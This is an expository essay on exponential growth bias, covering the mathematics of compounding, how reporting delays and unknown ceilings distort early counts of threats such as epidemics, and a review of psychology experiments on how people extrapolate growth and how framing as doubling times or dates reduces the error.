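# Exponential growth bias and the misreading of threats that start small

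## How compounding growth works and why it looks small at first

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a compounding quantity will become. A quantity compounds when its increase in each period is proportional to the amount already there, as with debts at compound interest, infections early in an epidemic, and bacteria in a fresh culture. Psychologists have studied the bias since the 1970s, and the usual starting point is a 1975 experiment by William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, describe the bias as a partial neglect of compounding. A person with the bias knows that the quantity is growing but leaves out some of the growth that comes from earlier growth.

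Legal scholars and economists have since used the bias to explain why people save too little and why governments react late to epidemics. The explanation is plausible, but officials can also underestimate a growing threat without misjudging compounding, and telling the two cases apart takes some arithmetic.

### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every period. If it starts at x₀ and gains c per period, then after t periods

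x(t) = x₀ + ct

*Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) gives the example of an author who adds five pages a day to a manuscript, whether it already has ten pages or a thousand.

Under exponential growth the increase depends on the current amount. If r is the growth rate, the quantity changes at the rate rx, and the solution is

x(t) = x₀e^(rt)

Here r is a net growth rate: new cases, members or copies appear at one rate, others disappear at another, and r is the difference. The doubling time T is the time at which e^(rT) equals 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives rT = ln 2, so

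T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

The doubling time does not depend on the starting amount. Going from 10 to 20 takes exactly as long as going from 5,000 to 10,000, which is the main reason compounding looks harmless at first. Taking logarithms of the growth formula gives ln x = ln x₀ + rt, a straight line with slope r, so steady exponential growth is easy to recognise on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, the same data stay near the bottom of the graph for most of the period and then climb steeply.

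Nothing compounds forever. The logistic model allows for this by multiplying the growth rate by the share of room that remains below a ceiling K:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

When x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the equation is almost the exponential one, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out. Growth is fastest when x reaches half of K, and after that it slows. The solution, in the form that *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (2013) gives, is

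x(t) = Kx₀e^(rt) / (K − x₀ + x₀e^(rt))

and if K becomes arbitrarily large, the exponential formula comes back.

### A threat that doubles every week

Suppose that a threat starts at 10 units, doubles every week and becomes unmanageable at 10,000. By week 5 it has reached 320, about 3% of the threshold. It will reach the threshold in just under 5 more weeks, because going from 320 to 10,000 takes 4.97 doublings. An observer who uses linear extrapolation, which adds the same increase in every period, would see that the threat grew by 160 in the last week, divide the remaining 9,680 units by 160 and conclude that the threshold is about 60 weeks away.

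| Week | Doubling every week | Adding 160 a week from week 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 | 320 |
| 6 | 640 | 480 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 640 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 800 |
| 9 | 5,120 | 960 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 1,120 |

The observer is right that the increase was 160 last week, but it will be 320 this week and 640 the week after. The threat is only at 3% of the threshold, but half the time it takes to reach the threshold has already passed.

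A person making a milder version of this mistake knows that the threat grows by 100% a week but applies that rate only to the present 320, like simple interest. They add 320 each week and estimate that the threat will reach the threshold in about 30 weeks, which is still six times too long.

The general formula for the time left before a quantity x reaches a threshold A is

time left = T × log₂(A/x)

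Errors in the count and the threshold affect the time left differently from errors in the doubling time, because the first two are inside the logarithm and the doubling time multiplies it. If the true count at week 5 were 640 instead of 320, the observer would have one week less. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 100,000, would add only 3.3 weeks. But if the threat doubled every two weeks instead of every week, the time left would also double, to 9.9 weeks.

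### What a reporting delay hides

Official counts usually trail the events they record, such as infections, by a reporting delay. If the delay lasts n doubling times, the count shows the quantity as it was n doublings ago, so the true figure is 2^n times the reported one. For a quantity that doubles weekly, a two-week delay means that an observer at week 5 sees 80 units when there are 320. The delay mattered in early 2020, when COVID-19 deaths in Europe were doubling about every three days.

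Brännström, Sjödin and Rocklöv (2022) reverse this relation to estimate the hidden number of infections in *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections From the Reported Number of Deaths*. If every victim died exactly S days after infection, and infections doubled every T days, infections would multiply by 2^(S/T) between a victim's infection and death. With S at 21 days and T at 4 days, the multiplier is about 38.

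But real delays vary, which makes the hidden rise smaller than the average delay suggests. During fast growth most infections are recent, so the deaths seen so far come disproportionately from people who died quickly. In Brännström and colleagues' example, where the delay averages 21 days with a standard deviation of 8, the simple formula overestimates infections by a factor of two. The 2^n rule is exact if the delay is fixed, but gives an upper bound if the delay varies and n is based on its average.

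Counts also miss some events altogether. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, combine the two problems in one expression. If the authorities record a fraction ρ of events after a delay τ, then

reported count = ρe^(−rτ) × true count

and a growing count crosses any alarm threshold late by (1/r) ln(1/ρ) + τ. Suppose that the authorities in the example record half of the units, one week late. Each defect costs one doubling time, so the reported count reaches 10,000 two weeks after the true one, when there are really 40,000 units. When a quantity is shrinking, the two defects pull against each other: missed events make the count fall below a threshold too early and the delay makes it fall too late. Parag and colleagues conclude that ordinary surveillance data give much weaker support for deciding when to start an intervention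 than for deciding when to relax one.

A count can be far too low and still show the right growth rate. Multiplying every figure by the same fraction lowers the line on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope, and a constant delay does the same while growth is steady. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* makes this point about constant under-reporting and adds that a falling reporting rate conceals growth. If the true count doubles each week while the share recorded falls by a quarter each week, the reported count grows by 50% a week instead of 100%.

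Reporting delays can also distort the growth rate if analysts sort events by the date they happened. Some reports for the latest days haven't arrived yet, so the curve seems to bend downward at its most recent end, which gets the most attention. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* compares growth rates from raw data with rates from a "nowcast", an estimate that fills in the reports still to come. The two rates agreed for older dates but diverged significantly over the last few weeks of data.

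### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Even a perfect count does not show how far the growth will go. If the same threat starts at 10 and initially doubles every week, it reaches 320 in week 5 with no ceiling, 315 with a ceiling of 20,000, and 301 with a ceiling of 5,000. These counts are within 6% of one another, and few real counts of epidemics or armed groups are that accurate. Yet with the ceiling of 5,000 the threat never reaches 10,000, while with the ceiling of 20,000 it does so about a week later than under pure exponential growth.

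Even precise early data may not show where growth will level off. For a true logistic curve, three exact measurements are enough in principle to fix the growth rate, the ceiling and the timing, but *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds that data from the early and middle stages leave an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. Sandberg and colleagues construct other S-shaped curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half of their ceiling, so no number of noise-free measurements before that point can reveal the ceiling. They also simulate two epidemics in populations with different patterns of immunity and incubation, and the case curves match for 18 days before separating widely.

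Fitting an S-curve anyway tends to produce false comfort. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, reports that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues report the same pattern, with early fits putting the turning point close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. They recommend treating such a ceiling as a lower bound in most cases.

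An epidemic curve can bend while growth is still exponential, because confinement can lower the growth rate without making it negative. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model with confinement to Spanish COVID-19 data up to 29 March 2020, when the curve was already bending. Their 95% interval ran from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth, and they put the probability of a peak under the existing measures at 26%. Spain did reach a peak around 18 April, but it had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not show whether the estimate was right. The uncertainty remained even when Castro and colleagues replaced the Spanish figures with complete, noiseless data from their own model.

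Information about where growth will stop has to come mostly from sources other than the early counts. For example, the size of the population limits how many people a disease can infect, and similar diseases may give a rough idea of where an outbreak will stop. Without such information, a small count that has doubled five times supports little more than a short-range projection.

### Four reasons for an official underestimate

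An official who treats the threat as minor at week 5, or as a problem for next year, may be working from a bad count or a wrong growth rate, failing to compound a known rate, or reluctant to act on a correct projection. Only the failure to compound is exponential growth bias. Teichman and Zamir also distinguish the bias from short-sightedness and procrastination, partly because different causes may need different remedies.

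| Reason | What the official believes at week 5 | Weeks left, by the official's reckoning | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad count | 80 units, doubling weekly | 7 | The projection follows correctly from the count in use, but later reconstruction gives a higher count |
| Wrong growth rate | 320 units, doubling every two weeks | 10 | The projection follows from a stated rate that was lower than the real one |
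| Failure to compound | 320 units, doubling weekly | 60 | The projection falls short of what the official's own count and rate imply |
| Reluctance to act | 320 units, doubling weekly | 5 | Internal projections were right, but action was missing or public statements were milder |

Showing that an official failed to account for compounding therefore requires knowing the count and growth rate the official used and the projection they made. A forecast that turned out far too low is not enough, since a bad count or a wrong growth rate can also produce one. How the official's forecast changed after new information can help identify the error. If a better count changes the forecast, the count was at least part of the problem. If the forecast jumps when somebody works out the doublings from figures the official already accepted, the official had not compounded the growth.

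A forecast can look linear because the official expects growth to slow. Forecasters sometimes have good reason to project a trend to continue more weakly than the data so far suggest, which they call trend damping. An official who expected a ceiling of 5,000 units would project about 3,400 for week 10 instead of 10,240, without making any error in compounding. If there turned out to be no ceiling, the official would have been wrong about the future growth rate. So it matters whether the official gave a reason for expecting a slowdown, and whether the evidence available at the time supported it.

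Reluctance is hard to judge from outside because waiting can be rational. In the decision model of Parag and colleagues, if correct decisions carry no loss, an authority should act once the probability that action is needed passes F/(F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a missed action. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a missed action, the authority should wait until it is 75% sure that action is needed. Minutes, private briefings and contingency orders are the best evidence of reluctance, since they can show that officials expected the growth and weighed it against something else.

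Public opinion may have been among the things officials weighed. Teichman and Zamir note that the bias can affect policy through voters as well as through officials. A government that projects the threat correctly may still hold back because its voters see no danger. Exponential growth bias then contributes to the delay even though the officials themselves do not have it.

The surviving record will often contain too little information for this test. If an official called a threat small but gave neither a growth rate nor a projection, there is nothing to check. Teichman and Zamir believe that the bias delays legal responses, but they concede that strong causal claims about its influence on policy are impossible and that the behavioural studies they review all concern decisions by individuals.

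Where the figures survive, we can estimate how much each error contributed. Suppose the official at week 5 has a count that is two weeks old and also extrapolates in a straight line. The official sees 80 units and a weekly increase of 40, and estimates that the threshold is 248 weeks away. Correcting only the outdated count reduces the estimate to about 60 weeks, while correcting only the straight-line extrapolation reduces it to 7, compared with a true figure of 5.

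## Experiments on how people extrapolate growth

A failure to compound is easier for experimenters to test than for historians, because experimenters choose the figures and can ask people for a projection. Wagenaar and Sagaria did this in 1975, and many later experiments are variations on theirs.

### The pollution index

Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for its value five years later if nothing stopped the growth. The figures are the powers of e from e¹ to e⁵, rounded to whole numbers, so the index grows about 2.7-fold each year and the answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Linear extrapolation, which adds the last annual increase of 93 five more times, gives only 613.

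Teichman and Zamir report that 90% of the participants gave an answer less than half the correct value, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

The finding about the two-thirds is much stronger evidence than the one about the 90%, because a small error in the yearly multiplier becomes large over five years of compounding. Someone who took the multiplier from the first two figures (7/3, or about 2.33) and compounded it correctly would answer about 10,200 and be among the 90%. But a slightly misread growth rate can't explain an answer below a tenth of the correct value. That answer requires treating the index as growing by a factor of less than 1.72 a year, when it more than doubled in every year shown.

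The error looks smaller when we measure it in time. The index would pass 2,200, a tenth of the correct value for the fifth year, after 2.7 years. Someone who answered 2,200 was therefore 2.3 years behind, almost half of the forecast period.

### A model of what people believe

Wagenaar and Sagaria summarised the answers in a model with two parameters. If a quantity starts at x₀ and grows by a proportion g in each period, its true value after t periods is x₀(1 + g)^t. The model says that people answer as if it were

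believed x(t) = a·x₀(1 + g)^(bt)

Here g is the growth over a whole period, so 1 + g equals e^r for a continuous growth rate r. An unbiased person has a = 1 and b = 1. The parameter b is the share of the compounding that the person takes into account, so with b = 0.2, ten periods of growth have the effect of two. The parameter a raises every answer by the same proportion at any growth rate. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, interprets a as an attempted correction by people who realise that the growth is faster than linear and raise their answer, but not far enough.

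To tell the two parameters apart, researchers need answers for several growth rates. Taking logarithms of the model gives

ln(believed x / x₀) = ln a + b·t·ln(1 + g)

so a plot of the logarithm of the answers against t·ln(1 + g) should be a straight line with slope b and intercept ln a. In the 1975 data, according to Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, b was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and about 0.04 for those who saw graphs. People differed mainly in a. Those who came closest to the truth did so by giving larger numbers for every series, and they were hardly more sensitive to the growth rate than anyone else. (In the original version a applies at every step instead of once, which changes its size but leaves b alone.)

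For the pollution index, b = 0.2 and a = 1 give an answer of about 400, which is below even the linear extrapolation.

An experiment from the first wave of COVID-19 gives a similar value of b. For *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) questioned students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, excluding those in mathematics, science and engineering. They described a country with 974 infections and asked for intuitive answers without a calculator. They told one group of 116 students the daily growth rate and asked how many people would be infected in 30 days.

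| Daily growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who answered too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| 26% | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |

The correct answers differ by a factor of 77, but the median answers by a factor of only 3. Fitting the model to both medians gives b ≈ 0.25 and a ≈ 2.7. The students seem to have been about as insensitive to the growth rate as the 1975 participants, though the fit doesn't test the model, since two parameters can always fit two medians.

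Economists have also proposed models with a single parameter, which Schonger and Sele set out alongside the original. Stango and Zinman fix a at 1 and keep only b. Levy and Tasoff use a weighted average of the true value and the value under simple growth, in which the rate applies only to the starting amount:

believed x(t) = w·x₀(1 + g)^t + (1 − w)·x₀(1 + gt)

A person with w = 0 ignores compounding, and a person with w = 1 is unbiased. Neither model fits both Swiss medians with a constant parameter. In Stango and Zinman's model, b must be 0.63 for the slow epidemic and 0.39 for the fast one, while in Levy and Tasoff's, w must be 0.15 and 0.006. The median is a crude summary of a group, and individuals may be more consistent than this, but it would still be risky to use somebody's bias at a low interest rate to predict their view of an epidemic.

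Schonger and Sele call all of these "as-if" models. They predict people's answers but are not meant to describe how people reach them, so a good fit does not show what causes the error.

### How far to trust the early experiments

In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) reviews a seminal study of how people extrapolate exponential growth, judges it seriously flawed, and observes that researchers cite it more and more often. Hamann adds that the case shows that even experienced researchers can underestimate exponential dynamics. The evidence for the bias should therefore not rest on any one founding experiment.

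A weakness of the 1975 design is that participants saw five numbers without being told what rule had produced them. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argues that no extrapolation is "correct" unless the experimenter states the rule. For example, a fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five pollution figures and reaches 4,353 five years later, yet someone who gave that answer would still be among the 90%. Asking people to assume that nothing stops the growth does not rule out this answer, because the polynomial never stops growing either.

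A person who sees 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 may also underestimate the growth rate and then compound the wrong rate correctly. Wagenaar and his colleagues believed something like this was happening. Experimenters have to tell participants the rate to isolate the failure to compound.

In 1983, Keren showed Canadian participants the price of an object over four years ($0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00) and told them that inflation was 70% a year. They had to predict the price 13 years later at the same rate of inflation. The correct answer is 3 × 1.7¹³, or $2,971. The median answer was $20.70, less than a hundredth of that.

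The Swiss students knew the rate too, and most of them also answered too low. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) reports that most participants expected retirement savings to grow linearly over 40 years and so grossly underestimated the final balance. Jones's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages from 1975, but people underestimate growth even when they know the rule.

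The direction of the error is more certain than its size. The error grows quickly with the growth rate and the forecast period, and experimenters choose both. At 9% a day, more than a third of the Swiss students did not underestimate the epidemic.

### Shrinking series, extra data and noisy graphs

Timmers and Wagenaar reversed the task by showing quantities that shrink. One of their examples runs 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and the correct value five years later is 3. This series shrinks by the same factor by which the pollution index grows. They gave 35 students at Utrecht 21 such series, allowed 30 seconds for each and asked for intuitive estimates.

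The students did much better than people who had seen growing series. About a quarter of them answered correctly, and the typical value of b was between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with around 0.2 for growing series. For the example series, a value in the middle of that range implies an answer of about 10 instead of the correct 3. That is off by a factor of three or four, compared with more than 50 for the pollution index when b is 0.2.

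People may do better partly because there is less room for error. The answer has to lie between 403 and zero, so people who stay near the figures on the page will be in roughly the right range. For a growing series, the right answer is far outside that range. Timmers and Wagenaar compare the growing series to a 1,000-kilogram weight, which can't show who is stronger because nobody can lift it. On this reading, b was low and almost uniform in the 1975 experiment partly because the task was too hard.

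They also asked some of the students when a shrinking quantity would reach a certain level, instead of how large it would be in a certain year. These answers were even more accurate. The correct year was always 1980, and even the third-quartile answers, toward the less accurate end of the group, were 1980 or 1982. The experiment tested only decline, so it doesn't show whether people are equally good at saying when a growing threat will cross a threshold.

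In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), the same two researchers then showed 128 psychology students at Leiden the same growth curves with three, five or seven data points. The pollution index, for example, was shown as 3, 20 and 148 in the short version and as 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148 in the long one.

Forecasts got worse when people were given more data points. For a curve like the pollution index, the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to the answers imply a typical forecast of about 780 with three points, 440 with five and 320 with seven. The correct value was about 8,100, lower than in the 1975 study because the forecast period was a little shorter. They had already found the same effect in experiments without numbers, which they named after the problem of duckweed gradually covering a pond.

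They had predicted this result because they assumed that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring figures. Adding points in between shrinks those differences without changing the underlying growth. The number of years the figures supposedly covered made no significant difference. If the effect carries over to epidemics, daily counts could make an outbreak seem to grow more slowly than weekly counts would. That inference is tentative, since the students had 20 seconds per problem and no further information.

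*Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested 521 people on scatterplots of linear and exponential trends. Some participants extrapolated by typing a number and others by pointing to a position on the graph. They extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias, but consistently underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy, as real counts are. The error was smaller when the graph showed a clean curve instead of scattered points, and among people who knew more mathematics.

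Asking people to point to where a trend on a graph will go is a useful check on the earlier work because it requires no arithmetic and no willingness to write down a huge number. People extend straight trends accurately in this task, so their underestimation of exponential growth is not a general inability to forecast from graphs.

### Linear extrapolation and the quadratic

The simplest explanation is that people anchor on the most recent increase and repeat it. Alternatively, they may notice the acceleration but mistake the curve for a quadratic, which also accelerates, but much less in the long run. We can compare both explanations with people's answers.

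| Rule | Pollution index, 5 years later | Price at 70% inflation, 13 years later | Infections at 26% a day, 30 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last increase | 613 | $19 | no earlier figures given |
| Best-fitting quadratic | about 950 | $55 | no earlier figures given |
| Applying the growth rate to the latest figure only | about 1,400 | $30 | about 8,600 |
| Compounding | about 22,000 | $2,971 | about 1 million |
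| What people answered | two-thirds below about 2,200 | median $20.70 | median 15,000 |

For the pollution index, all three mistaken rules give less than a tenth of the correct answer, so we can't infer from the famous result which rule people used, if any. The median price is closest to the linear extrapolation. The median number of infections is well above the simple-growth figure, which suggests that the typical Swiss student allowed for some compounding.

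Other results count against linear extrapolation as a general account. In the shrinking example, the last decrease was 694, so repeating it would take the series from 403 to below zero within a year. Timmers and Wagenaar point out that linear extrapolation would exaggerate the decline, but their students underestimated it. Wagenaar and Timmers also report that people who extrapolated year by year multiplied by the same factor at every step, so they were compounding, but with a factor that was much too small.

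Jones prefers the quadratic. The best-fitting quadratic for Keren's prices gives $0.62, $1.01, $1.79 and $2.99 for the four years shown, all within three cents of the actual prices, so someone could easily confuse the two curves. But its forecast for 13 years later is $55 instead of $2,971. Jones adds that the model with a and b seems to require people who know the rate to replace it with a wrong one, which they have no reason to do. They are more likely to picture a different curve.

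Keren replied that the existing data could not show which model was right. According to Keren, a small shift of the baseline in Jones's graphs would make the same results support the exponential model. Keren also objected that the quadratic has three parameters, while the rival model has two, and that the quadratic's parameters have no clear psychological meaning.

The experiment with extra data points is a better test of at least one version of Jones's idea. If people fit the simplest polynomial that passes through every point, their forecasts should rise as the number of points rises. For the curve that starts at 3 and reaches 148, the polynomial forecast rises from 737 with three points to 2,625 with five and 4,035 with seven. The students' forecasts fell instead, and agreed with the polynomial forecast only with three points.

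A looser version of the idea has fared better. Ciccione and colleagues could explain their data with a model in which people judge graphs almost optimally but occasionally mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic. Under this model, some people see the right curve on some trials and the wrong one on others. Noise makes the confusion more likely by hiding the small differences between the curves. This explanation is perhaps the most relevant to judging early counts, since an observer usually has a short, noisy series and no stated growth rate.

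### Arithmetic

People may also guess badly because they cannot do the calculation, even if they understand compounding. Few people can work out 3 × 1.7¹³ in their heads, and the experimenters often allowed only 20 or 30 seconds or asked participants not to use formal methods.

The difficulty of calculating exponential growth doesn't by itself explain why people mostly underestimate it, because a person who knows that the answer is out of reach could guess too high as easily as too low. To produce a consistent underestimate, difficulty must combine with something else, such as a habit of staying close to the numbers on the page. The results of Ciccione and colleagues' pointing task are also hard to explain by difficulty with calculation alone.

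Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, distinguish arithmetic problems, which a pocket calculator would solve, from conceptual ones, such as misunderstanding exponential growth or being overwhelmed by a complicated task. Officials and analysts usually have calculators, so arithmetic problems are a weak explanation for errors in a written forecast that a department had weeks to prepare. They are a better explanation for a minister's mistaken first reaction to a number in a meeting.

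### Trend damping

People may also underestimate growth because they expect it to slow down. The psychologists Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers argued in 2013 that this tendency, called trend damping, is an adaptation to the world outside the laboratory, where most trends fade. A product that doubles its sales this year will probably not do so next year. Someone who has learned this from experience will forecast less growth than the data suggest, and will usually be right.

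Harvey and Reimers found that people forecast more change than the data justified when trends were very gentle or already slowing down. This is evidence against the simpler view that people start from the last figure and adjust too little, which would make every forecast too flat. People seem to have forecast unusual trends as if they were closer to the kind of trend they were used to.

Keren's cultural comparison fits well with damping, the tendency to expect fast trends to fade. Keren repeated the price experiment in Israel, where people had recently lived through high inflation. The Israelis also underestimated future prices, but by much less than the Canadians. People who had watched prices keep rising had less reason to expect a fast trend to fade. However, the two countries differ in other ways, and both Keren and Jones attribute the result to experience without invoking damping.

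Ciccione and colleagues' results for linear trends are harder to explain by damping. If people generally expected trends to fade, they should have underestimated the linear ones too, but they hardly did. Perhaps people expect acceleration to fade but steady trends to continue. Their forecasts would then look almost the same as if they had mistaken an exponential for a quadratic.

Damping is sensible when the forecaster doesn't know where the growth will stop and similar trends have usually faded. It fails when a process is still far from its limits, such as an epidemic in which nearly everyone is susceptible and nobody has changed their behaviour. It also fails when forecasters apply a habit learned from slow trends to a fast one. In the earlier example of a threat that doubles every week, the official's expected ceiling of 5,000 units would be too low by a factor of three at week 10 if the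 doubling continued.

A forecaster who expects a ceiling will be too low if growth continues, and one who keeps doubling the figure will be too high by the same factor if the ceiling is real. Which forecaster does better depends on how often growth of that kind fades within five weeks. An experimenter who assumes from the start that it never does will always judge doubling to be the better forecast.

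In most of these experiments, however, the question ruled out a slowdown. Keren fixed the inflation rate, Schonger and Sele gave a daily growth rate, and Wagenaar and Timmers asked people to assume that the process would continue uninhibited. A participant who predicted a slowdown anyway either did not accept the assumption or could not suppress the habit of expecting one. We can call that an error within the experiment, but it is weak evidence of whether the same person would forecast a real epidemic badly.

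### Whether people know that they err

Cordes and colleagues paid participants for accuracy and asked them how good they thought their intuitive judgements were. The participants greatly overestimated their accuracy. They were also willing to pay more for a calculator than it would have earned them, often far more, and the price they offered had little to do with how much it would help with the task. They apparently knew that the sums were hard but did not understand which part of their error came from the sums.

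People are better at expecting this mistake in others than at avoiding it themselves. At the end of their experiment, Schonger and Sele showed the students the question about 26% daily growth again and asked how most other participants had answered. In the group that knew the growth rate, 83% said that most had answered too low or far too low. Since 90% of the same group had themselves answered too low, at least 73% must have both made the error and expected it of most others.

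These students may have thought they were the exception, which would fit the overconfidence that Cordes and colleagues found. Or they may have suspected that their answer was too low without knowing by how much. A student who guessed 5,000, remembered that people underestimate such things and tripled the guess would have reached the median answer of 15,000, which was still too low by a factor of 67.

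## How presentation changes the error, and whether correcting it changes behaviour

Knowing about the bias did little to protect the Swiss students from it, but a different wording of the same question helped a great deal. The 116 students who were told the daily growth rate were one of four groups in a larger experiment, which Schonger and Sele (2020) describe in full in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. All 459 students considered the same epidemic, which started with 974 cases. Half were told its daily growth rate and half the equivalent doubling time. Within each half, some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days and others how long the epidemic would take to reach a million cases.

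### Growth rates, doubling times and dates

| Question | Growth stated as | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth or the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast epidemic | 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| | doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| Cases after 30 days, slow epidemic | 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| | doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
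| Cases avoided by slowing the epidemic | from 26% to 9% a day | 986,330 | 8,600 | 94% |
| | from 3 to 8 days | 984,271 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Days to a million cases, fast epidemic | 26% a day | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| | doubling every 3 days | 30 | 30 | 21% |
| Days to a million cases, slow epidemic | 9% a day | 80 | 90 | 54% |
| | doubling every 8 days | 80 | 80 | 28% |
| Days gained by slowing the epidemic | from 26% to 9% a day | 50 | 60 | 44% |
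| | from 3 to 8 days | 50 | 50 | 36% |

The students probably did better with doubling times because they could do the arithmetic, whereas few people can work out 1.26 multiplied by itself 30 times. Rounding 974 up to 1,000 and doubling it eight times gives exactly 256,000, the median answer for the fast epidemic. The correct number of doublings is ten, so the typical student may have compounded properly but stopped two doublings early.

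If that is right, doubling times mostly remove an arithmetic problem. Anyone who has only a growth rate can estimate the doubling time with the rule of 72, which Schonger and Sele recommend, by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. For 9% a day the rule gives 8 days, and for 26% it gives 2.8 days, when the actual doubling time is 3.

Asking for a date helped even more. Timmers and Wagenaar had found that people were good at saying when a shrinking quantity would reach a given level, and the Swiss results extend this to growth. When students were told the fast epidemic's doubling time and asked when it would reach a million cases, most did not put the date too late.

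Students who estimated dates were more accurate than those who estimated cases, even when all the errors are measured in days. Converting them makes the comparison fair, because a huge mistake in cases can be a small mistake in days. At 26% a day, the epidemic passes 15,000 cases on day 12, so the median student who was told the growth rate and estimated cases was 18 days behind. The median student who was told the doubling time and estimated cases was 6 days behind. The median students who estimated the date were right to the day.

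This is a problem for any model in which people have a fixed, flattened picture of growth. Fitting the Wagenaar and Sagaria model to the growth-rate group's two median case counts gives parameters of b ≈ 0.25 and a ≈ 2.7, which imply that the fast epidemic would take about 100 days to reach a million cases. When similar students were asked directly how long it would take, their median answer was 30 days. So the parameters describe answers to one kind of question, and it is risky to treat them as a measure of what somebody believes about an epidemic.

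The size of the improvement is uncertain for several reasons. Thirty days is an obvious round guess for an epidemic that lasts "about a month", although this can't explain the median of 80 days for the slow one. The students received the same fee however well they answered. A low share of answers that were too late also doesn't mean the rest were accurate, because some were too early.

In both groups of students who estimated dates, 66% thought that most participants had named too long a period for the fast epidemic. Only 42% of one group and 21% of the other had done so. The students seem to have known that people generally underestimate exponential growth, without knowing when this applies.

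### The value of slowing growth

The students undervalued measures against the epidemic even more than they underestimated the epidemic itself. Part of the explanation is mathematical. If a measure lowers the growth rate from r₁ to r₂, then after t days the share of cases it has avoided is

share avoided = 1 − e^(−(r₁ − r₂)t)

The benefit of slowing an epidemic grows over time. Lowering daily growth from 26% to 9% avoids 35% of cases by day 3, 77% by day 10 and nearly 99% by day 30. Someone who assumed that cases fall in proportion to the growth rate would expect about two-thirds fewer cases, because the rate fell by about two-thirds.

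But misjudging the two epidemics explains only part of the error. The number of cases avoided is the difference between the fast epidemic and the slow one, and each student forecast both. Schonger and Sele could therefore compare each student's estimate of the cases avoided with the number implied by that student's own forecasts. Among students who were asked about cases avoided first, 66% of those given growth rates and 76% of those given doubling times gave a smaller number than their forecasts implied.

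In their 2021 analysis, Schonger and Sele also measured how much students' estimates of the benefit rose with the number of avoided cases their own forecasts implied. For each additional avoided case implied, the estimate rose by only 0.37 cases with growth rates and 0.14 with doubling times, whereas a consistent student's estimate would rise by 1. These slopes are probably somewhat too low, because the analysis left out anyone whose estimate of the benefit exceeded their forecast for the fast epidemic. The simpler comparison in percentages does not have this problem.

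When students made the two forecasts first, the slopes rose to 0.69 and 0.81, which suggests that many did not think of the benefit as a difference between two epidemics until they had both numbers in front of them. An adviser explaining the value of a restriction should therefore show both forecasts, or state the benefit as time gained. When students were given doubling times, their median estimate of the time gained was exactly right.

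This makes it harder to explain why an official response was slow. An official may forecast the growth correctly but underestimate how much an early measure would achieve, and so decide that it isn't worth imposing. The official's error is failing to compound the effect of the measure, but because the forecast was right, it can look like reluctance to act. To tell the two apart, a historian would need both the forecast of the threat and the official's estimate of what the measure would do.

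### Linear and logarithmic graphs

During the pandemic, most people saw exponential growth in graphs. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the gap from 10 to 100 is as large as the gap from 100 to 1,000. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which people extend accurately. A logarithmic axis should therefore remove much of the bias, if people can read it.

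The most favourable evidence comes from Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. In April 2020 they showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of five invented epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. They plotted each epidemic on both linear and logarithmic scales, with the case axis ending at 1,000 or at 10,000. The longer axis imitated a common kind of newspaper graph, which shows a country early in its outbreak alongside one much further along, such as Italy.

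With logarithmic axes, the average forecast was close to correct for the slowest epidemic, which grew by an average of 31% a day. For the next slowest, which averaged 34%, it was better than with linear axes. For the three faster epidemics, logarithmic graphs had a clear advantage only over linear graphs with the long axis, which produced the worst underestimates because they compress an early outbreak into the bottom of the graph. The length of a logarithmic axis made no difference.

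Two details weaken the result a little. Hutzler and colleagues discarded answers above 50,000, five times the largest correct answer, but had no matching rule for answers that were far too low. They also made the growth rates fall over time, as they had in the real epidemic, so the curves bent even on a logarithmic scale. Extending such a curve in a straight line would give too high a number, so the volunteers who came close to the correct answer can't simply have done that.

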